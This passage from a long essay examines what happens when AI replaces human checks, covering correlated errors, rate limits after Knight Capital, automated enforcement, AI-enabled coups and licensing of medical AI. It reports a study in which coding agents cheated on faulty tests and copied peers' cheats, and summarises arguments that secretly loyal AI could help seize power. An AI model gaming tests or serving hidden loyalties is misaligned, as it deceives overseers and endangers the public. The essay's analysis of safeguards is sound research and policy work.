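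A broader study suggests that the result does not depend on one geometry problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among three programs by the same model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Rewording the request made little difference. Mixing models raised the figure to 44 percent, but no combination beat the best single model.

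Nogueira and colleagues, unlike Kim and Hossain, found that the stronger models' failures were more distinctive than the weaker ones'. Failures may overlap differently in programming than in judging answers, or the results may differ because Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. The disagreement is a good reason not to assume that one correlation applies to every task.

### Whether a second AI will refuse

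The second clerk at a bank is also there to refuse payments that the first clerk should not make. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in AI agents that could see one another's work.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told them not to tailor a program to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Vaid counted it as cheating if, for example, an agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

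Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents using this model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' programs, and this record marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

Agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. When agents with no teammates read a statement that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that statement. The agents seem to have treated acceptance by an automatic check as permission to cheat, although their instructions still forbade it. Vaid also gives a simpler explanation, that the record showed agents a method that worked. Both probably contributed,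 since many agents copied even cheats that the record marked as rejected.

In one experiment, which resembles the arrangement at the bank, another agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each program before it was labelled in the record. This reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though the same model cheated readily when writing the programs. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can be a strict reviewer of conduct it would engage in itself. However, the cheating was visible in the code, and a reviewer might do worse with fraud that someone had tried to hide.

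The cheating spread despite the rejections. The rejected programs stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would prevent this.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't choose a checker by reputation and would have to test it on the job it will do.

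Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When a teammate warned that the test was faulty and the record had not yet labelled the cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the record had accepted the cheat, 82 percent still cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. An AI that can object only after a payment has gone through is therefore too late to stop it, and may also have little influence on the other agents.

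Vaid's experiments had no human comparison group, so they cannot show that people would have behaved better. The missile officers in Montana who cheated on their tests, or knew about it and kept quiet, suggest that people also follow their colleagues' example. But a person who tries to corrupt a colleague risks being reported, while someone who fails to get past an AI can often just try again. If the AI wrongly approves a disguised payment 10 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65 percent.

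### What a rule for two AIs would need to say

The easiest rule to write would require the two systems to come from different developers. This helps a little, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying model. In a small test of AI code reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, Zietsman (2026) found that Amazon's ran on an Anthropic model. A rule would at least have to refer to the underlying models rather than the companies that sell them.

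If one administrator can rewrite the instructions of both AIs, that person can get past both checks alone. A rule meant to prevent fraud should put different people in charge of the two systems, keep a log of every refusal, and send a refused payment to a person instead of allowing another try.

Giving the second AI different information may help more than choosing one from a different developer. Zietsman's reviewers looked for planted errors in short programs without seeing the rules the programs were supposed to follow. One program broke a medical coding rule that the cause of an injury, such as a fall, may not be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed this error in all five attempts. Automatic tests based on the written rules caught it and the four other errors. This was almost guaranteed because whoever wrote the tests knew where the errors were, but the result shows why a reviewer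 needs something to check the work against.

At the bank, the second AI should therefore read the customer's original instruction and work out the amount before it sees the first AI's answer, much as a second nurse should calculate a dose independently. This can still fail if the instruction is ambiguous, since both AIs may misread it the same way. Where possible, an ordinary program that checks a fixed rule should do part of the work. It can't judge whether a payment makes sense, but it won't share a language model's misunderstandings.

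The rule could also require the company to measure how much the two systems' errors overlap. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the first system's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently. If the checker misses 40 percent of the first system's errors but only 1 percent of the others, the ratio is 40. The company would have to repeat the measurement whenever either model changed, and measure each kind of error separately.

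Detecting a large overlap between two AIs' errors does not take many cases. If both AIs are wrong 1 percent of the time, an independent checker will miss about one in 100 of the first one's errors, while a checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the first one's will miss about 40 in 100. Proving that the two almost never make the same error is much harder. If n tests produce no shared error, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of shared errors is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests, and below one in a billion, about 3 billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rates are that low. Measured overlap could therefore support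 a rule for ordinary bank payments, but not one for flight controls or nuclear weapons.

The remaining option is to keep a person in one of the two roles. People and language models learn differently, so a person's errors probably overlap less with an AI's than a second AI's would, although Ghanem acknowledges that this needs measuring too. The advantage shrinks if the person sees the AI's answer first, so Ghanem suggests recording the person's judgement before revealing the AI's.

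A person can't check every payment if there are thousands a day. The company could send the person only the cases in which two AIs disagree, but then the person would never see the errors that both AIs make, so the person must also check a random sample of the cases in which they agree. If both are wrong in 40 of every 10,000 cases, a sample of 100 will probably contain no shared errors. The person would have to check about 750 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

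## Limits that existed because people are slow and few

A bank clerk can't process thousands of payments a day, which also limits how many the clerk can get wrong. Lawmakers capped the number of smears a technician may read, but they set no cap for many other kinds of work because people's slowness already limited the volume. Automation can remove that kind of limit without anyone repealing or breaking a rule. Financial markets automated early, so they have the longest record of what happens once such limits are gone.

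### How typing speed limited mistakes

Suppose a clerk who needs ten seconds to type an order to buy shares has misunderstood the instructions. The clerk can send 270 wrong orders in 45 minutes, and a colleague may well notice the mistake before then.

Human slowness prevented long, fast runs of orders, but it did not limit the size of a single order. In December 2005, Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of a Japanese company for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. It lost about 40 billion yen, partly because a fault in the Tokyo exchange's software blocked its attempts to cancel the order.

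On May 6, 2010, an American investment company sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. An earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours, partly because people entered some of the orders by hand. This time a program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, without regard to price. Share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within the hour, an event now known as the Flash Crash. Federal investigators concluded that the sale had set off the crash, although the futures exchange disputed this.

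### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in American listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, described how the router failed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

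1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on August 1. The code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
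4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
6. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it that it had already bought or sold enough.

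Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. A clerk taking ten seconds per trade and working eight hours a day would have needed more than five years to make them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million.

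Knight already had a limit that might have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a maximum position of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the position grow on a monitoring screen that did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. If the position grew steadily, it passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point would have limited the loss to about $140,000, assuming Knight lost the same percentage of the position's value. Orders already on their way would have added to that, but the total would still have been far smaller than the actual loss.

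### Checks, halts and off switches

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident, and the rule's main requirements were in force well before Knight's loss. A broker's systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset price or size limits or that look like duplicates. They must also be designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

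Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed a certificate that mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

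In *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013), the SEC announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. The prospect of such losses probably gives brokers a stronger reason than the fine to install good controls, but it had not led Knight to do so.

The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it misbehaved, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, includes automatic halts among its lessons for other brokers. European Union rules have gone further since 2018, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm may repeat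 a strategy before the system switches it off until a person turns it back on, which restricts repeated trades much as a clerk's typing speed once did.

US stock exchanges have their own halts. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13 percent fall, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

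Evidence on how well these controls work is mixed and comes mostly from individual episodes. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. Five seconds would hardly have helped human traders, but it was apparently long enough for automated buyers to return. But on August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 stocks and funds, which made it harder to work out what funds holding the paused shares were worth. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four days because traders seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt.

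Price-based halts would also have missed much of Knight's mistake, because the firm's trades helped move prices by more than 5 percent in only 75 stocks, about half of those it traded.

Checks on individual orders suit this problem better, provided they block orders instead of just warning about them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators found that the trader had been able to dismiss a list of 711 warnings without scrolling past the first few. Brokers rarely publicise the mistakes that their checks stop completely, so the public record probably makes the checks look less effective than they are.

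### Laws written for patchy enforcement

Police officers are also slow and few, so most speeding goes unpunished. Legislators know this and may set larger fines to compensate. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that many laws rest on such assumptions, and that automating their enforcement makes them harsher even though their wording stays the same.

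Suppose a commuter speeds on 200 trips a year, the fine is $200, and the police catch one speeding trip in 400. Speeding then costs the commuter an average of $100 a year. If a camera catches every trip, the same speeding costs $40,000 a year. Most people would slow down long before that, which is the purpose of the law. But someone who drifts over the limit through inattention would still pay far more than the legislators intended.

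*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that Hartzog helped design, in which computer science students wrote programs to enforce a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. In the experiment, a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in a one-hour commute, on a route that never had more than two police cars. The students had to decide whether a series of readings above the limit was one offence or many, a problem that the Oxford blog Practical Ethics also discusses. Police officers seldom face this question, because pulling a driver over ends the offence.

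Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. If a government automates one, they propose that it deliberately preserve inefficiency and human judgement in the others. For instance, a police officer in Modesto, California, personally reviewed the violations that red-light cameras recorded. The officer usually spent a few hours a day reviewing about 40 violations, and rejected around 20 percent because of bad photographs or other doubts. If "a few hours" means three, reviewing the 500 tickets from that one commute would have taken the officer more than 37 hours.

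Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot. The law can also restrict a machine's use directly. Police need authorisation to tap a telephone, so the law as well as their equipment limits how many calls they can listen to. Hartzog and colleagues would even let people use some countermeasures, such as masks that defeat facial recognition.

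They give two main reasons for keeping this slack. A person can recognise a good excuse that the programmers did not foresee, such as a driver's need to rush somebody to hospital. And societies sometimes change their laws because people have broken them, as in the campaigns of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, which perfect enforcement might have made impossible.

But patchy enforcement is also arbitrary, because officers can stop only a few of the people who speed and may choose them unfairly. *Location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), a study in *Science*, used location records from drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, minority drivers were 33 percent more likely than white drivers to be ticketed for speeding, and their fines were 34 percent higher. Hartzog and colleagues accept that police discretion has this problem,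 and cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who pointed out that automatic enforcement could also end traffic stops that officers use as a pretext to look for other crimes.

However, cameras don't guarantee equal treatment. The Wire's *Traffic cameras in Chicago disproportionately ticket Black and Latino motorists* describes this disparity in a system where no officer chooses whom to stop. Street design may be partly to blame, since wide, fast roads encourage speeding, and cameras record it wherever a city installs them.

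For speeding, it seems better to write the leniency down than to rely on a shortage of police. A city could publish a tolerated margin above the limit, issue at most one ticket per trip, and lower the fine because drivers are more likely to be caught. Many red-light cameras already allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Hartzog and colleagues prefer inefficient enforcement partly because it avoids setting the terms of leniency in advance, but a driver can't challenge an officer's unwritten tolerance. Their argument is stronger for offences such as marching without a permit, where it is hard to say in advance which violations a society should tolerate.

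### Abuses that needed many helpers

A government that wants to break the law has historically needed many people to go along with it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered parliament, but many carried out their orders half-heartedly. Lawmakers still managed to meet, and within hours they voted to end martial law.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines took over these people's jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power with few or no human allies, and strikes would lose much of their force. The report also warns that the head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him or her, and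 that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on companies' internal use of AI, adds that human intermediaries usually leave a paper trail, so a plot without them would be harder to detect.

A plot is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of 10 people then stays secret with probability 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. For a plot of 500, the figure is less than 1 percent. Replacing 490 of the 500 with obedient machines would raise it to about 90 percent. Machines that could refuse would not fully restore the protection if they all ran the same model, since 490 copies would tend to make the same decision.

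But people's decisions aren't independent either. The LessWrong essay *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that a leader who seizes power from within does not need most people's active help. The leader only has to deter opponents, by making each step so ambiguous that doing nothing seems sensible. Hitler, Putin, Orbán and Erdoğan all hollowed out electoral systems without military force. If that is right, drone armies matter less than Forethought suggests, because the human check was already weak against a sitting leader. The essay still treats an AI-assisted seizure of power as a serious danger, and predicts that AI will help make one permanent.

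Other critics doubt that AI gives rulers so much control. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the example of a system that scans a million people for ten real threats. If it is 99 percent accurate, it will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Investigating them all takes staff and creates new opponents, while a stricter threshold lets more real threats through. They also point out that Iran's cameras did not stop the mass protests of January 2026. The government survived by having armed men shoot protesters. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, reject the idea that AI simply favours autocracies.

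These are good objections to claims about surveillance, but they only partly answer Forethought. Iran's rulers still needed people willing to shoot. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues more generally that even after a state identifies an opponent, it needs people to stop them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Forethought's scenario begins when machines can do that work too. The main disagreement is therefore about whether, and how soon, armies and police forces will replace the people who carry out orders with machines. Forethought acknowledges that this would take AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

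Its proposed safeguards are meant to recreate the old dependence on many people. Military AI should refuse illegal orders, governments should buy it from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. The last is probably the most dependable, because it does not require a machine to judge during a constitutional crisis whether an order is legal.

### Writing the limit down

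A company can replace human slowness with a *rate limit*, a cap on how much a system may do in a given time. A bank might allow an AI agent 100 payments an hour. The bank can set this limit exactly, which it could never do with a clerk's typing speed. For example, it could choose the number of payments its staff could trace and reverse if something went wrong.

The drawback of this precision is that a rate limit restricts only what it counts, whereas a slow clerk is slow at everything, including things the bank never thought to restrict. An agent limited to 100 payments an hour can still make 100 enormous ones. Knight's router had a cap on the prices it could offer, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss and would not have limited the number of trades. A bank would need separate limits on the number of payments, their total value, and perhaps how many go to new recipients.

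Copying creates another loophole. If the limit applies to each agent, a bank that runs 50 copies can make 5,000 payments an hour while every copy complies. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, which would make a limit per copy almost meaningless. The American smear cap avoids this problem by covering all of a technician's jobs together. The market access rule requires a total limit for each customer and for the broker as a whole. But a customer with accounts at five brokers has five separate limits, and none of the brokers may know the overall total. To close that gap, an organization that can see all the activity, such as an exchange or a payment network, has to apply the limit.

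A written limit is also much easier to raise. To double the number of clerks, a bank has to hire and train people, which takes months, and many employees will notice. An administrator can double a software limit in seconds. According to The Wire, Chicago's most recent expansion of traffic enforcement similarly came mainly from lowering the speed at which existing cameras triggered a ticket, not from installing more cameras.

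Banks could guard against careless or dishonest increases to a limit by requiring a second person's approval and a day's delay before an increase takes effect, while letting any responsible employee lower the limit at once. These rules would do little to restrain a head of government who can dismiss anyone who objects. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that get in their way. For military or police AI, the power to raise the limit would therefore have to belong to someone the leader cannot dismiss, such as a court or a legislature.

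## Licensing exams and the powers that come with a licence

Before a bank limits an AI agent's payments, somebody must decide that the agent is fit to make any. Doctors, pilots and drivers show that they are fit to do their work by getting a licence, and licences come first on Rinehart's list of laws that keep work in human hands. Licensing assumes that competence is unproven until somebody tests it. This is as true of software as of people, so there is still a reason to test when the work is automated. But passing a test proves less about a machine than about a person, and most of the other powers that come with a licence assume that its holder is one particular person with a career to lose.

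### What a pass proves about a person

The first exam for an American medical licence has at most 280 questions. A student who could answer 70 percent of all possible questions will usually score between 65 and 75 percent, so the exam measures knowledge well enough. But the examiners don't see whether the student can calm a frightened patient or notice that a patient's account is inconsistent. They rely on the fact that people who know this much medicine have nearly always trained in hospitals too, where they learn these skills.

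For people, it is reasonable to grant a licence on the basis of an exam. Norcini and colleagues reported in 2014 that among foreign-trained doctors treating heart patients in Pennsylvania, each extra point on a written licensing exam was associated with a 0.2 percent lower death rate among their patients. Until 2020, American medical students also had to take an exam in which they examined actors playing patients. Nearly all of them passed, and two critics calculated that the exam cost about a million dollars for every student who failed it twice. The examiners suspended it during the pandemic and never brought it back.

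Suppose that 70 percent of candidates can take a good medical history, and that 90 percent of them pass the written exam, compared with 30 percent of the others. A pass then raises the chance that a candidate has the skill from 70 to 88 percent. Now suppose that 70 percent of AI systems can also take a good history, but that systems with and without the skill pass at the same rate, 95 percent. A pass then leaves the chance that a system has the skill at 70 percent.

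The second case better describes language models, because they learn mostly from text. That text includes medical textbooks and often old exam questions, but few of the habits a student picks up on a ward. Law has the same problem. Rinehart cites research which found that lawyers owe their advantage more to skill with procedures and relationships than to abstract knowledge of the law.

### Chatbots that did better without their users

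*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether LLMs' medical knowledge carries over to helping people. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

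The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
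| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the models' knowledge did not reach the users' final answers, for two reasons. First, users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only 7 of those users added more later. The models therefore mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. Second, users often failed to recognise the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate than those suggestions.

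The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. The models' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Results from simulated patients, played by a language model, were better than the real participants' results and only weakly predicted them.

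The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. All three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. But they could already name the conditions, so more knowledge would not fix the weakness that Bean and colleagues found in exams.

### A system that asks the questions

Newer systems can lead the conversation themselves. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, which starts with a little information about a case, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

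In MAI-DxO, a single model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests per round. The third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, the fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the MAI-DxO study, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

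The comparison somewhat favours the machine. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the study did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle such cases. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, which Microsoft's arrangement then amplified.

Even so, the 47-point gap is too large to dismiss, and asking for evidence step by step is much closer to a doctor's work than answering multiple-choice questions. The main difference from the Oxford study is that MAI-DxO questioned a simulation based on a written case, so it did not have to draw the facts out of a confused or embarrassed person or persuade that person to act on the result. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were misleading in this respect. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish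 how patients would fare and that a hospital study is planned.

A good exam for a medical AI would therefore bring back actors playing patients. The old exam was poor value for medical students because each student had to be tested separately, but one exam can cover every copy of an AI system. A thousand sessions at $500 each would cost $500,000, about what 385 students paid in fees for the old exam. Some of the patients should be played by ordinary people who don't know which details matter, since trained actors may describe their symptoms too well.

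### What else a licence does

Passing the exam gets a doctor into a system with several other parts:

- **Supervised practice.** New doctors treat patients under supervision before they practise alone. In Utah, some graduates without a hospital training post can work as associate physicians. Varner Powell, in *Associate physician licensing requirements in Utah*, explains that a supervising doctor stays responsible for all the care they give. The doctor may not supervise more than three full-time associates.
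- **Identity.** A licence belongs to one named person, so a patient or a hospital can look up that person's record.
- **Suspension.** A medical board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising.
- **Insurance and duties.** Many doctors must carry insurance and keep up their training. Utah already has a special licence for prescribing online, and the Utah Administrative Code's *Online Prescribing, Dispensing, and Facilitation Licensing Act Rule* has sections on liability insurance, approved drugs and audit reports.
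- **Restricted supply.** Nobody else may do the work, which keeps out incompetent people but also keeps out competition.

A few duties become pointless when software does the work. For example, Utah's rules forbid doctors to prescribe themselves certain addictive drugs, which software cannot take. But the rules also place limits on prescribing for people who are dependent on drugs, and such prescribing is still dangerous when software does it.

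The evidence for supervised practice is fairly good. In a 2005 study, Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 American doctors disciplined by medical boards with 469 classmates. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally as students. Low grades and test scores were also associated with later discipline, but more weakly. So supervisors can see warning signs that exams don't detect.

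Requiring a licence at all has sometimes saved lives. Anderson, Brown and colleagues found that American laws requiring midwives to be licensed, introduced between 1900 and 1940, reduced deaths in childbirth by around 6 or 7 percent. But those laws set a minimum where there had been none, and the evidence that tightening modern rules improves quality is weak. A 2015 White House review found an improvement in only 2 of 12 studies.

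Licences raise incomes. Kleiner and Krueger estimated in 2013 that a licence was associated with about 18 percent higher pay. A later study by Kleiner and colleagues examined rules on who may prescribe. Where states restricted nurse practitioners more tightly, a child's check-up cost 3 to 16 percent more, with no detectable difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Restricting supply more than basic competence requires therefore seems mainly to protect incomes. Suspension and insurance clearly exist for the public's benefit, although nobody can observe how much harm a suspended doctor would have done.

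### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic has begun using AI to handle prescription renewals, a task that used to require a medical licence. Doctronic noted in its application to the state that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary-care doctors in at least part of the county. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow this use of AI, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

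A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025:

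- The system may renew listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment, and the list excludes controlled substances.
- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.
- Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review.
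- The state may end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

This resembles a new doctor's supervised practice, but 250 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. If the system makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 500, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 250 renewals include no such mistake. With all 1,250 patients, the chance falls to 8 percent. The state later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and it still needs state approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

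Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it was overcautious 31 percent of the time. A presentation by the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* project reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as with one another.

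These are good early results, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the reviewers would not know about it. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if its reviewers telephoned some of the patients and took their histories again.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a chance for a doctor to adjust the dose and notice that a drug has stopped working, and that without this check patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Doctronic claims in its application that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Each description probably fits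 some doctors. If a doctor only signs the renewal, the patient loses little by automation, and Doctronic's list of questions may be an improvement.

The state refused to suspend the trial. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal. They also pointed out that patients must see a doctor, in person or by video, at regular intervals, which directly addresses the board's concern.

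The arrangements for responsibility are less convincing. A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, but the signed agreement waives enforcement of several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber, relies on the AI, and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the doctor's licence is largely safe, even though the state's public answers describe the licensing standards for such doctors as "untouched". The agreement also doesn't limit how many renewals can go out under one doctor's name, whereas a doctor can supervise only three associates.

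According to the state's answers, every prescribing agreement also requires insurance or self-insurance. The company's obligations in the original Doctronic agreement include adequate financial resources but not insurance, so the state may have added that requirement later.

Utah has since expanded its trials to include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reported in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In the acne trial, the AI may start a treatment, and the rules are stricter. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move past this stage only after doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should make it stop. After a severe injury, doctors must resume full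 review. Doctronic's results would fail a 95 percent test if only the first doctor's opinion counted and pass if either doctor's did, so such a rule has to specify whose agreement counts.

For the long term, Utah's presentation suggests licensing medical AI, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a federal bill that would let AI prescribe approved drugs where state law authorises it.

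### Tickets for driverless cars

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because nobody was driving. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine of its own. The company must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit.

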